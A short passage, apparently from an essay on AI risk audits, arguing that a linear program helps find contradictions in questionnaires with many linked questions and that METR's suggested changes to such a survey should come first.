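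A careful reader can sometimes find the missing question without a linear program. METR found the one about acceleration by reading Anthropic's argument. The program is more useful when a questionnaire has a dozen or more linked questions, because contradictions among several answers are easy to overlook.

METR's changes should come first, because they take almost no effort and would produce the more precise answers the check needs. The check would then require a few overlapping questions, a short computer program and some of the auditor's time. The auditor would spend most of that time getting agreement on what the events mean and how they are linked, which would make the survey clearer even if nobody ran the program.
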